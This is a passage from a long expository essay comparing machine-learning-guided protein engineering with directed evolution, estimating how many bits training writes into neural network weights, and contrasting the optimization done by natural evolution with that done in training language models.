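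Proteins suit this kind of test because the candidates, the objective and the measurements are easy to define. A protein is a chain built from 20 kinds of amino acid, so an experimenter who varies k positions has 20ᵏ candidates. The objective is one measured number, such as how tightly the protein binds an antibody. Measuring a variant takes one assay, and assays take up most of the time and money. If k is small, a laboratory can measure nearly every candidate once, and researchers can then simulate any search using the stored results.

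### How directed evolution gets stuck

Directed evolution starts from a protein that does the desired job, if only weakly. The experimenter makes mutated copies of its gene, puts them into bacteria so that each colony produces one variant, measures the variants, and uses the best one as the parent of the next round. Frances Arnold, a co-author of several of the studies below, shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this method.

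Varying four positions gives 160,000 candidates. If each mutation had the same effect regardless of the amino acids at the other positions, 77 assays would always be enough to find the best candidate: one for the parent and one for each of the 19 alternatives at each position. With epistasis, a mutation's effect depends on those other amino acids, so these assays can miss the best candidate, especially when two mutations each lower fitness alone but raise it together.

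In *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*, Nicholas Wu, Lei Dai and colleagues (2016) studied such obstacles in GB1, a chain of 56 amino acids from a bacterial protein that binds antibodies. They varied four positions they already knew to interact strongly and measured 149,361 of the 160,000 variants. Fitness reflects how much of a variant folds properly and how tightly it binds, with natural GB1 set to 1. Only 2.4 percent of variants did better than natural GB1, and the best scored 8.76. *How far can you go?*, a review of protein landscapes, notes that the 15 best variants share no amino acid with natural GB1 at these positions, so a search that starts from natural GB1 has to change all four to reach any of them.

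Four amino acid changes can happen in 24 orders. Nicholas Wu and colleagues examined 29 cases in which making all four changes led to the only fitness peak among the 16 combinations of old and new amino acids. Depending on the case, fitness rose at every step in 1 to 12 of the 24 orders. Longer routes avoid many of the steps that lower fitness, for instance by temporarily using a third amino acid at one position. When such routes were allowed, the share of variants with an uphill path to all 15 peaks fitter than natural GB1 rose from 34 to 93 percent.

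### Letting a model choose

Directed evolution keeps the winner of each round and, as *Machine learning-guided directed evolution for protein engineering* (2018) notes, discards the information in the variants that did not improve. A model-guided search uses the data from those variants too. The experimenter measures and sequences a first batch, often drawn at random, and fits a model that predicts fitness from sequence. The model then scores every untested combination, which a computer can do easily when there are only 160,000. The experimenter tests a batch with promising scores and can add the results to the data for another round.

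*Active learning-assisted directed evolution* (Yang, Lal and colleagues, 2025) compared three rules for choosing the next batch of variants. The greedy rule takes those with the highest predicted fitness. The upper confidence bound adds a bonus for uncertainty in the prediction. Thompson sampling draws one plausible fitness function from the model and takes the variant that scores highest on it. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several neural networks on different random samples of the data and measure how much their predictions differ. Such ensembles gave the most consistent results in simulations, but the models with the most accurate uncertainty estimates did not always find the best variants.

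Some models also use a protein language model, which learns patterns in natural protein sequences much as an ordinary language model does in text. In the same simulations, using one had little advantage over simply recording the amino acid at each position.

### 570 assays on GB1

In *Machine Learning-Assisted Directed Protein Evolution with Combinatorial Libraries* (2019), Zachary Wu, Jennifer Kan and colleagues simulated three searches using the GB1 measurements. The first was a single-mutation walk, which tests every alternative at all four positions, keeps the best mutation, locks that position, and repeats with the remaining positions. The second tested 527 random variants and recombined the amino acids of the best three. The third trained small neural networks on 470 random variants and tested the 100 with the highest predictions.

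| Method | Found the best variant (%) | Average final fitness | Gain over blind sampling (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-mutation walk | 4.9 | 5.41 | 3.7 |
| Recombination | 4.0 | 5.93 | 3.4 |
| Model-guided search | 8.2 | 6.42 | 4.4 |

The last column shows active information, measured against 570 random draws, which would include the best variant 0.38 percent of the time. The model adds about 0.7 bits to what the walk achieves, even though its predictions had an average correlation of only 0.41 with the true fitness of new variants. A search can work without accurate predictions for every variant, as long as good variants are common among the 100 it tests.

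The equal budget of 570 assays depends on how the laboratory makes its variants. The walk tests only 190 different variants, 76 in the first round and then 57, 38 and 19. Zachary Wu and colleagues count three assays for each, because someone who picks colonies at random from a mixed library has to pick about three per variant to see 95 percent of the variants. A laboratory that orders each gene individually would need only 190 assays for the walk, less than half of the roughly 400 that the model needs to match the walk's results. With 570 assays, it could run three walks from random starting variants, and at least one of them would find the best variant about 14 percent of the time, compared with 8.2 percent for the model. The model-guided search would still need only two rounds instead of four.

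The walk's own rules also cause many of its failures. Nicholas Wu and colleagues estimate that GB1 has only 30 true peaks. From 99 percent of variants, a search that always takes the best single mutation ends on one of the 15 peaks fitter than natural GB1. The walk in the contest ended at 869 variants, 138 of which had less than 5 percent of natural GB1's fitness. Most of these endpoints can't be true peaks. The walk stopped there because it had locked every position and could not revise an earlier choice. The contest is therefore good evidence against this particular walk, but much weaker evidence against mutation and selection in general.

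### Sixteen landscapes

A single landscape chosen for its strong interactions may not be typical. Li (2025), in *Evaluation of the Generalizability of Machine Learning-Assisted Protein Engineering Methods*, reports a comparison, done with five co-authors, on 16 landscapes, each varying three or four positions. In the easiest, a bacterial antitoxin, 92 percent of variants work, and one mutation can reverse the effect of another in 31 percent of pairwise interactions. In one of the hardest, part of an enzyme called TrpB, these figures are 2 and 63 percent. GB1 lies in between, at 23 and 40 percent.

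Model-guided searches did better than directed evolution throughout, and by a wider margin on landscapes that were harder to climb. Li and co-authors judged difficulty by six features, including the share of working variants, the number of local peaks and the frequency of reversals. The advantage was greatest when the search combined several rounds with "focused training," which draws the first batch from the eighth of all variants that a predictor ranks highest using evolutionary, structural or stability data. Narrowing the pool to this eighth provides 3 bits of selection before the first assay.

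These comparisons don't always use equal numbers of assays. On a four-position landscape, the simplest walk in Li's comparison uses 77 variants, while the last round alone of a two-round model-guided search uses 96. The simulations by Yang and colleagues gave the model 480 variants, enough for six such walks. The results are useful to a laboratory that can run a few hundred assays, but they don't establish that model-guided search produces more improvement per assay.

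A laboratory also has to choose a method before it knows how rugged its landscape is. In *Sequence-free landscape inference for directed evolution*, Towers, James and colleagues (2026) propose estimating ruggedness from a mutating population's measured traits and mutation rate, without sequencing. If this works well in practice, it would help laboratories tell when a model is worth the extra effort.

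The benchmarks still cover few proteins. Ten of the 16 landscapes come from TrpB. *CombinGym*, a newer collection of measurements on combined mutations, has 14 datasets from only nine proteins.

### Laboratory campaigns

Yang and colleagues also improved a real enzyme, a heat-stable microbial protein, for a reaction not found in nature. The product comes in two forms, and the starting enzyme gave only a 12 percent yield of the one they wanted. They varied five positions, which gives 3.2 million candidates. No single mutation improved the result significantly, and three combinations of the best single mutations also failed, so a greedy walk had no significant improvement to start from.

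| Batch | Assays | Best variant's yield of the desired form (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting enzyme | – | 12 |
| Random variants, then first designed batch | 384 + 90 | about 86 |
| Second designed batch | 90 | 93 |

The 384 random picks contained 216 different usable variants. Over the whole campaign, the yield rose by 81 percentage points in 564 assays, or about 14 points per 100 assays. The second designed batch added only about 7 points in 90 assays, partly because the yield was already close to its maximum.

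Nearly a third of the first designed batch did better than the best of the 216 random variants. A new random variant would have about a 1 in 217 chance of doing that, so the model provided about 6 bits of selection per designed variant. But some of the improvement came before the model made any predictions. Several of the random variants already produced much more of the desired form than anything the researchers had tested before, and directed evolution could also start by changing five positions at once.

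The campaign had no directed evolution control. Yang and colleagues estimate that a greedy walk would have taken about five rounds instead of three and needed more screening. But they acknowledge that proving their method's advantage would require testing every possible greedy walk.

Zachary Wu and colleagues ran a laboratory counterpart to the GB1 contest, using models to evolve an enzyme that bonds carbon to silicon. The starting enzyme made a mixture of two mirror-image products, with 88 percent in one form. After 805 assays across seven positions, they had one enzyme that made 96.5 percent of that form and another that made 89.5 percent of the opposite form. Even if we count all 805 assays toward the second enzyme, the share of the opposite form rose by nearly 10 points per 100 assays. This rate isn't directly comparable with the 14 points above, because the enzymes and objectives differ.

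The best variant in the first round favored its main product by 93 percentage points when first tested, but by only 86 when retested. Luck had inflated the first result, as it did for the perturbed language models chosen on 200 problems, so a fair comparison of evolution and model-guided design has to retest the winners from both.

*Engineering highly active nuclease enzymes with machine learning and high-throughput screening* directly compares model-guided design with directed evolution in the laboratory. Its method, TeleProt, combined evolutionary and experimental data to improve an enzyme that breaks down the bacterial films on chronic wounds. After several rounds, TeleProt's best enzyme was significantly better than the best from directed evolution. This is the most relevant kind of evidence, although it concerns only one enzyme.

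Newer methods aim to reduce the number of assays further. According to the review *Foundation models in bioinformatics*, EVOLVEpro improved properties of six proteins by up to 100-fold using little experimental data. The 100-fold figure is for the most successful case, and calculating improvement per assay would also require the number of assays. Arc Institute's *MULTI-evolve* trains its models on about 200 variants. The institute's claim that other recent machine learning approaches need tens of thousands of measurements or 5 to 10 rounds is too sweeping, since the five-position campaign needed only 396 different variants and three rounds.

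*Low-N Protein Activity Optimization with FolDE* points out a weakness of the greedy rule, which is that the variants with the highest predictions tend to resemble one another, so testing them gives the model little new information for the next round. FolDE addresses this mainly by supplementing the measurements with a protein language model's outputs. In simulations on 20 proteins, it found 23 percent more of the top tenth of mutants than the best alternative. *Efficient, Few-shot Directed Evolution with Energy Rank Alignment* (Ibarraran, Chennakesavalu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses experimental rankings of variants to adjust the language model itself, and reports needing fewer data points than competing methods.

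Laboratories have little reason to publish failed campaigns, so published gains probably overstate what a typical project achieves. This bias affects directed evolution as well as model-guided design, but it distorts side-by-side comparisons less than it distorts reports of single successes.

### What natural selection had already supplied

Protein language models make the comparison harder to interpret because they learn from proteins that natural selection has already filtered. Hie, Shanker and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient evolution of human antibodies from general protein language models*, improved antibodies with mutations selected with such models, without giving the models any information about what the antibodies were supposed to bind. The information used to select the mutations came from natural sequences, so counting assays leaves out the search that natural selection had already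 done.

This head start seems to matter less when the goal is unlike anything in nature. Li found that six general predictors could predict enzyme activity on unfamiliar starting materials but failed on reactions new to nature. Predictors that also used information about the starting materials worked across all the reactions tested. The standard predictors also correlated poorly with the objective in the five-position campaign. Yang and colleagues used a random first batch and a model that didn't include a language model, so their result is good evidence that learning from the assays alone can be enough.

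Training such a model costs little compared with months of laboratory work. Their model was an ensemble of five small networks that started with 216 examples, which required very little computation. Sequencing every variant in the first batch and ordering exact genes for later batches add more to the cost. Pretraining a protein language model takes far more computation, but many projects can share the result.

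Even without a language model, the researchers started from a protein produced by natural selection. Nearly all of the 216 random variants remained active with up to five positions changed, probably because the protein was unusually stable. The researchers also knew from earlier work which five of its roughly 200 positions to vary. None of these campaigns tested whether a model can design a working protein without starting from a natural one.

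Models also become less reliable further from the variants they were trained on. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* used a model to design new versions of the enzyme DHFR. Designs close to the training data worked, but those further away did not, and the paper describes the model's predicted peak, 79 mutations away, as unreliable. Simulated contests on four positions can't reveal this problem, because a few hundred random variants are spread across the whole space. All 56 positions of GB1 allow about 7 × 10⁷² sequences, too many for any model to score one by one, and almost all of them are far from any measured protein.

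## How many bits does training write into a network's weights?

A protein model trained on 216 measurements can't contain more information about the protein than those measurements supplied, however many weights it has. The same limit applies to language models, so a network's size in memory is a poor guide to how much it has learned. A model with 8 billion 16-bit parameters takes up 128 billion bits both before and after training, but experiments suggest that such a model can memorize about 29 billion bits of its training data. In another experiment, a 208-bit update substantially improved a model's score on math problems.

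### Four ways to count

A network's storage size is the number of weights times the number of bits used per weight. The description length of the weights is the length of the shortest code for them, given a prior that the sender and receiver share. An untrained network has a very short description, because the receiver can regenerate its random weights from the initialization program and a seed.

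The information that the weights hold about the training data is the amount by which knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about that particular dataset. The bits saved in encoding the data are a separate quantity, equal to the data's length under a simple code minus its length under a code based on the model's predictions. This saving can far exceed the storage size of the weights, because a regularity learned once saves bits every time it occurs. If the 8-billion-parameter model saves 1 bit on each of 15 trillion tokens, it saves over 100 times as many bits as its weights occupy.

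Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that image networks can reach 100 percent accuracy on randomly labeled training images. Such a network's weights contain a lot of information about the labels. But random labels can't be compressed, so describing the weights takes at least as many bits as the network saves on the labels.

### Weights that need not be exact

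In the compression scheme that Goldblum and colleagues used, a sender gives a receiver who already has the inputs a trained network plus corrections for its errors, from which the receiver can recover the labels. Sending every weight at full precision wastes bits if many nearby values would work equally well. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) explains how to recover those bits with the "bits back" argument. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) traces the idea to work by Wallace in 1990.

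Suppose a single weight has 1,024 possible values, all equally likely under the prior, so transmitting one value takes 10 bits. After training, 64 of the values fit the data equally well, and the sender uses 6 bits of another message to choose among them. The receiver reconstructs the labels from the weight and the corrections to its predictions, then runs the same learning algorithm to find the same 64 values. The sender's choice among them reveals the 6 bits of the other message. Subtracting those bits leaves 10 − 6 = 4 bits for the weight itself. Finding one of the 64 values by random guessing would also take 4 bits of selection.

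In general, if P is the prior and Q is the distribution of acceptable values after training, the price of a weight is

Σ Q(w) log₂(Q(w)/P(w)).

For a bell-shaped prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1 takes 2.8 bits to send. With a standard deviation of 0.5, it takes 0.6 bits. Adding noise to the weights reduces the number of bits needed to send them but makes the corrections longer. Hinton and van Camp trained networks to minimize the total.

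Neural networks often have directions in which the weights can move without changing the predictions. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, extend description length to such networks using singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that handles this redundancy. In the classical theory, describing d weights learned from n examples takes about (d/2) log₂ n bits. Urdshals and colleagues prove that the main term for their code is λ log₂ n, where λ is the learning coefficient. The volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the optimum is roughly proportional to ε^λ for small ε.

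With a single weight w, a loss of w² gives λ = 1/2 and a loss of w⁴ gives λ = 1/4, because w⁴ is much flatter near its minimum. With a million examples, the main term is about 10 bits for w² and 5 bits for w⁴.

Urdshals and colleagues also estimated λ for the Pythia family of language models, with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and measured how much they could compress each model before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates tended to be harder to compress. When they compressed the models by rounding the weights, the relationship was linear over much of training. This is encouraging, but both measurements are indirect, since nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer. The theorem also assumes that some setting of the weights reproduces the source of the data exactly.

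### Sending the labels while learning

Prequential coding transmits a dataset's labels without transmitting the network's weights. The sender and receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first label using the network's prediction, which takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gave that label. Both then train their networks on the label in exactly the same way before the sender encodes the next one. By the end, the receiver has all the labels and a trained network identical to the sender's.

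Suppose every label is 1, but the learner has to discover this. After seeing k ones, it predicts another with probability (k + 1)/(k + 2). The first label takes 1 bit to encode, the second 0.58 and the fifteenth 0.09. All fifteen take log₂ 16 = 4 bits. Encoding them all with the final predictor would take only 1.3 bits, so learning accounts for the other 2.7.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) call this difference excess description length in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, and calculate it using the final model's loss on new examples. On a plot of the loss during training, it is the area between the curve and its final level. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) uses essentially the same area to estimate the final model's description length.

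Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the prequential code contains a description of the model. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) makes this rigorous by proving that the description length of the trained weights is at most the prequential regret, the extra code length due to learning. The prior in this result is the distribution of weights that the training algorithm produces from the given inputs, so the description may be short only for a receiver who has both the algorithm and the inputs.

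Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the labels of the 60,000 training images in MNIST:

| Code | Length (bits) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels without a model | 199,000 | 10 |
| Network with 32 bits per weight | over 8.6 million | 98.4 |
| Compressed network | over 400,000 | 98.4 |
| Bits back | 22,200 | 98.2 |
| Prequential | 4,100 | 99.5 |

The rows use different networks, and the two lengths marked "over" count only the weights, but the range is still large. A network that takes up millions of bits can be part of a 4,100-bit description of the labels. The bits-back code was much longer than the prequential code, even though training explicitly minimized its length.

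The area under the loss curve is only an upper bound because it also depends on how fast the network learns. A lower learning rate may produce much the same final model but a larger area. Over 15 trillion tokens, an average excess of 0.01 bits per token adds up to 150 billion bits, more than the 8-billion-parameter model can physically hold.

### How much can a network memorize?

To measure capacity, researchers train networks on data with a known information content and add more until the networks can't store it all. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, used invented biographies. Each person had a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and pronoun, which together held about 48 bits, not counting the name. The wording varied, so a network had to learn the facts instead of particular sentences.

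After about 1,000 exposures to each fact, networks of many sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. After 100 exposures they stored about 1 bit. Rounding the weights to 8 bits did not reduce capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7 bits per parameter. When useless text made up seven eighths of the training data, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20. Marking the useful text with a special token limited the drop to a factor of 2.

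Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random tokens, which left the networks nothing to generalize from. In their paper, *How much do language models memorize?*, each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 704 bits. A network's memorization is the total information in the sequences minus the number of bits needed to encode them using the network's predictions. Memorization rose with the size of the dataset until it reached the network's capacity, about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits per weight instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. These are lower bounds, because gradient descent may not find the weights that store the most.

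Morris and colleagues count every bit of fixed sequences, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, even though their networks also have to learn the many ways of wording them. The two experiments also differ in training length. The largest network in Morris and colleagues' capacity table could hold about 36,000 sequences, and if trained on that many, it would have seen each one over 50,000 times. Neither paper determines which difference matters most.

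Later work confirms that there is no single constant for bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' method to random labels and found only 0.78 bits per parameter for its family of small transformers. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual knowledge to estimate the sizes of closed models, cites an estimate that memorizing every fact in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Allen-Zhu and Li had calculated that 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The two estimates cover different collections of facts, but they are far enough apart to justify caution about extrapolating from small experiments.

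At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize 28.8 billion bits, or about 0.002 bits for each of 15 trillion training tokens. According to *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), a post by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, language model datasets usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token. At that rate, the model could memorize only about 0.2 percent of its training text word for word.

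The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates about 3 bits per token for GPT-4, but this figure measures storage size. It also assumes a trillion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which is only 10 tokens per parameter instead of nearly 1,900.

None of these numbers measures skill, since a network filled with random sequences can reproduce them and do nothing else. A table of sums for every pair of numbers from 0 to 999 takes about 11 million bits, while a short program for addition takes far fewer and works on larger numbers. When Morris and colleagues trained networks on real text, the networks memorized more of particular passages until they were full, then less as they learned patterns that many passages share. A network that has learned such patterns may therefore store less about its training data and predict new text better.

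### What a pass-or-fail reward can supply

In supervised learning, every token of an example can carry information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most 1 bit per episode, so a million episodes supply at most a million bits.

Thinking Machines derive this limit for policy gradient methods. The update from one answer is a direction multiplied by a number. The direction, which makes the answer more likely, depends only on the model and the answer. The reward affects only the number, so the update can't contain more information about the reward function than that number does.

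An episode provides a full bit only if passing and failing are equally likely. If 1 percent of answers pass, the average is 0.08 bits, and if none do, it is zero. *bits per sample*, a post on Dwarkesh Patel's site, treats learning per unit of compute as samples per operation times bits per sample. The better-known problem with reinforcement learning is that it gets fewer samples from the same compute, because each reward requires a long answer. For most of training, each sample also carries less information.

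Thinking Machines trained a model on about 10,000 math problems with 32 answers to each, which could supply at most 1 bit per answer, or 320,000 bits. The smallest standard version of LoRA, with about 3 million trainable parameters on that model, learned as well as full fine-tuning. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on 5.3 million episodes. At 1 bit each, they supplied less than 0.02 percent of what even an 8-billion-parameter model can memorize. This limit doesn't apply to all reinforcement learning, since an algorithm that also learns to predict its observations could get more than 1 bit from each episode.

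An evolution strategy can get less information from the same answers if it uses only each model copy's total score. A copy tested on 200 problems can get one of 201 totals, which carries at most 7.7 bits. An update based on 30 copies gets at most about 230 bits from 6,000 answers, while a policy gradient method could get up to 6,000 bits. Evolution strategies still fine-tune language models successfully, which suggests that some of these tasks require very little information.

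### Thirteen parameters

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) tested how small an update can be. Their method, TinyLoRA, first finds the directions in which each weight matrix acts most strongly. It then combines fixed random matrices to adjust how the weight matrix acts along those directions. Training changes only the coefficients of this combination, and many layers can share them, so a handful of numbers can alter the whole network.

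They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has 7.6 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. With 13 trainable parameters of 16 bits each, the update took up 26 bytes, or 208 bits. Accuracy depended heavily on the training signal:

| Trainable parameters | Reinforcement learning (%) | Supervised fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 76 |
| 13 | 91 | 83 |
| 120 | 95 | 84 |

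Supervised fine-tuning worked best with at least a million parameters. Morris and colleagues suggest this is because a worked solution contains many details, such as wording and layout, that don't affect whether it is correct, and supervised learning trains the model to reproduce them all. When the model is trained with rewards instead, features that help produce correct answers are reinforced over many samples, while the effects of irrelevant features tend to cancel out.

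This explanation is plausible, but the supervised examples also came from outside the model, whereas reinforcement learning used the model's own answers. The investment firm Bridgewater (2026) describes a method that partly separates these factors. It first trains a large teacher with rewards, then trains a TinyLoRA student to match the teacher's predictions on text the student generates. The student gets feedback on every token, yet its update is only a few kilobytes, so detailed feedback doesn't always require a large update.

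Earlier research on intrinsic dimension also found that small updates can be enough. Researchers train a network only within a random low-dimensional slice of its weight space and find the smallest dimension that reaches a chosen level of performance. For networks that started from random weights, the code lengths that Blier and Ollivier derived from such experiments imply about 290 dimensions for 90 percent accuracy on MNIST and 2,900 for 70 percent on CIFAR10, a set of small color photographs.

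Pretraining can greatly reduce how much later training has to write into the weights. Urdshals and colleagues cite a result by Aghajanyan and co-authors in which training 200 parameters was enough to bring RoBERTa, a language model with 335 million parameters, to 90 percent of its fully fine-tuned performance at judging whether two sentences meant the same thing. The training was supervised, but each label carried at most 1 bit, like a pass-or-fail reward. This fits the idea that the amount of detail in the target matters more than whether the method is reinforcement learning.

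Even when the intrinsic dimension is low, searching only a small slice of the weight space doesn't always help. Cendra and colleagues found that random search within a 64-dimensional slice did no better than random search over all the weights with the same number of evaluations. Urdshals and colleagues caution that it is unclear how the intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning relates to the effective dimension of the full pretrained model.

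### Selecting an ability or teaching one

Counting bits is informative even though 208 bits can raise accuracy by 15 percentage points. The count limits how many outcomes training can distinguish, not how different those outcomes are. Suppose a model can already translate English into 1,024 languages, and its user wants one of them. A single sample translation can identify the language, which takes 10 bits, and this changes every sentence the model then writes. With pass-or-fail feedback on one language at a time, finding the right one would take about 512 tries on average. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* reports 60 small training runs on a similar task, memorizing a hidden number, and the results fit this reasoning.

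In the TinyLoRA experiments, training seems to have selected abilities the models already had more than it taught them new ones. Larger models needed smaller updates to get most of the benefit. Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as comparable Qwen models, perhaps because Qwen's pretraining data included similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the necessary knowledge and that training mainly changed its style, for instance by making its answers longer.

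The starting accuracy also depended on the setup. A second experiment used harder training problems and took the model's scores before training from another paper. In that experiment, the model started at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, and training 13 parameters raised its score to only 91.8. Much of the 15-point gain in the first experiment may therefore have come from adapting to the prompt or answer format. But scores on harder tests improved too, and the average over six benchmarks rose from 40.3 to 50.1 percent with 13 parameters, about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning. All these tests were in mathematics.

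Selection and teaching can raise accuracy by the same amount, so accuracy alone can't distinguish them. Donoway and colleagues propose looking at how excess description length changes as the training set grows. If an ability is already present, a few examples should be enough to lower the loss, and further examples should add little to the total. If a model has to learn thousands of unrelated facts, the total should keep growing. Learning the answer format also lowers the loss early, which is easy to mistake for a new ability. The measure also weights everything by frequency, so an important skill needed for one input in a thousand would barely affect it.

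Longer reinforcement learning could supply enough information to teach a model a lot. At 48 bits per person, 5.3 million bits could encode Allen-Zhu and Li's facts about 110,000 people. The low information content of rewards therefore doesn't prove that reinforcement learning only selects among existing abilities. Comparing Pass@K scores before and after training is a more direct test.

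## How much optimization has a trained network undergone compared with evolution?

According to one estimate, animal nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations between the first neurons and modern humans. That is about 200 trillion times the operations used to train Grok 4, a language model that xAI released in 2025, which outside estimates put at about 5 × 10²⁶. The order reverses when the comparison is based on information capacity, because even a model with 8 billion parameters can memorize about five times as much as the human genome can hold.

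### Counting operations

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) used the 10⁴¹ figure to help forecast when companies could afford to train an AI system with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution. If engineers search at least as efficiently as natural selection did, they should need no more computation than evolution used. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) lists the three inputs that are multiplied to get the figure. Neurons appeared about a billion years ago, or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. About 10²¹ animals were alive at any time, and the average animal performed 10⁴ operations per second, about as many as a nematode worm. According to Epoch AI, Cotra gave this approach only 10 percent of the weight in her forecast.

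Cotra also estimates that a human brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 32 years. Training Grok 4 therefore took about as much computation as 500 brains perform in that time. Training newer models has probably taken more, but even if it took a hundred times as much, evolution would still have used 2 trillion times more computation.

Shulman and Bostrom had already made a similar estimate in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). They assume that the world's animals have 10²⁵ neurons, about a tenth of them in insects, and estimate how fast a computer would have to be to simulate a billion years of neural activity in one year. They get 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second, though the inputs they list give 10³⁴ at the low end. Over a year, the corrected range is 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ operations. The range is wide because a detailed model of a neuron takes about 10 billion times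 as much computation as a very simple one.

Simulating all this activity may be unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a short test might measure an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain performs in a lifetime. Much of natural selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as defenses against parasites. They say that avoiding such inefficiencies could save 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude. Taking 25 orders of magnitude off Cotra's figure would leave 10¹⁶ operations, which one modern AI chip could perform in about ten seconds. With this much uncertainty, we can infer very little from the total about how hard it is to find intelligence by searching.

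Including the world the animals lived in would raise Cotra's estimate, which counts only their brains. Ahuja and Schmidt calculate that running one copy of the computer game *Minecraft* for a billion years would take only 5 × 10²⁷ operations, a negligible addition. But if each of the 10²¹ animals needed its own copy, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸. Another critic they cite counts a simulation of every atom and gets 10⁶⁰.

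Counting Earth's animals may also understate the optimization behind intelligence, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence evolved. Shulman and Bostrom consider the possibility that intelligence evolves on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Earth's history would then include about 3,300 bits of selection among planets, which the count would miss. They conclude that the evolutionary record rules out many, but not all, of the specific ways intelligence could be this hard to evolve. Ahuja and Schmidt report Ege Erdil's estimate that correcting for this effect adds at most six orders of magnitude, but the estimate depends on a particular model of how often civilizations arise.

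### Counting trials

If the 10²¹ animals alive at any one time in Cotra's estimate each lived for about a month, roughly 10³¹ animals have lived since the first neurons. A language model might train on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³). If each life and each token counts as one trial, evolution has run nearly 10¹⁸ times as many trials.

Most of those animals were not our ancestors, though, and selection among beetles did not shape the human genome. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 7 million years ago, or 280,000 generations at 25 years each. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that the human population was under 10 million before agriculture. If it stayed below that for all 280,000 generations, fewer than 3 trillion individuals lived in that time. By this count, the selection that separated humans from chimpanzees involved fewer trials than the language model's training.

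Counting updates gives yet another ratio. If the average generation in our line of descent took a year, there have been about a billion generations since the first neurons. A model that trains on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 15 million makes a million updates, about a thousandth as many. But each gradient gives a direction for every weight, while a generation of selection depends only on which animals reproduced.

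### Counting bits

Cotra gives the size of the human genome as 750 megabytes, or 6 billion bits. This is the genome's storage capacity, and selection has probably determined only a small part of its contents. If that part is a tenth, selection accounts for at most 600 million bits.

The number of generations sets another limit on how much information selection can supply. If two of every eight offspring survive to reproduce, selection supplies at most 2 bits per generation under the simplest accounting. A billion generations could then supply 2 billion bits, and the 280,000 generations since the split from chimpanzees could supply 560,000 bits, or 70 kilobytes. Some of those bits would have gone into removing harmful new mutations rather than adding information. But recombination can raise the limit considerably, as MacKay's model, discussed earlier, shows, so 70 kilobytes is not a firm limit.

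At the measured capacity of 3.6 bits per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter model can memorize about 29 billion bits. The 5.3 million pass-or-fail rewards used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero could supply up to 5.3 million bits. That is over nine times the 560,000 bits that the simple limit allows for human evolution since the split from chimpanzees. Few people would conclude that this training run accomplished more than human evolution did. A bit count doesn't measure what the bits control, and a small change to a genome can alter how a whole brain develops.

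### Why operations can't be converted into optimization

The table uses Grok 4 for operations and the 8-billion-parameter model for everything else.

| Unit | Evolution | Trained network | Evolution ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 10⁴¹ | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10¹⁴ |
| Lives or tokens | 10³¹ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 7 × 10¹⁷ |
| Generations or gradient steps | 10⁹ | 10⁶ | 1,000 |
| Storage or memorization capacity (bits) | 6 × 10⁹ | 2.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.2 |

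We can't convert operations into optimization without knowing how much optimization each operation produces. Running a finished network a trillion times uses a great deal of computation but doesn't optimize the network. Similarly, most of the neural activity in Cotra's count kept animals alive without directly changing their genes.

Training the 8-billion-parameter model takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, or 2.5 × 10¹³ for each bit it can memorize. Evolution used about 1.7 × 10³¹ operations for each bit in the human genome, about 7 × 10¹⁷ times as many. This overstates the gap, because the same operations also produced the genomes of every other species. Dividing them among 10 million species would reduce the ratio to about 70 billion, if the genomes were all as large as ours and had nothing in common.

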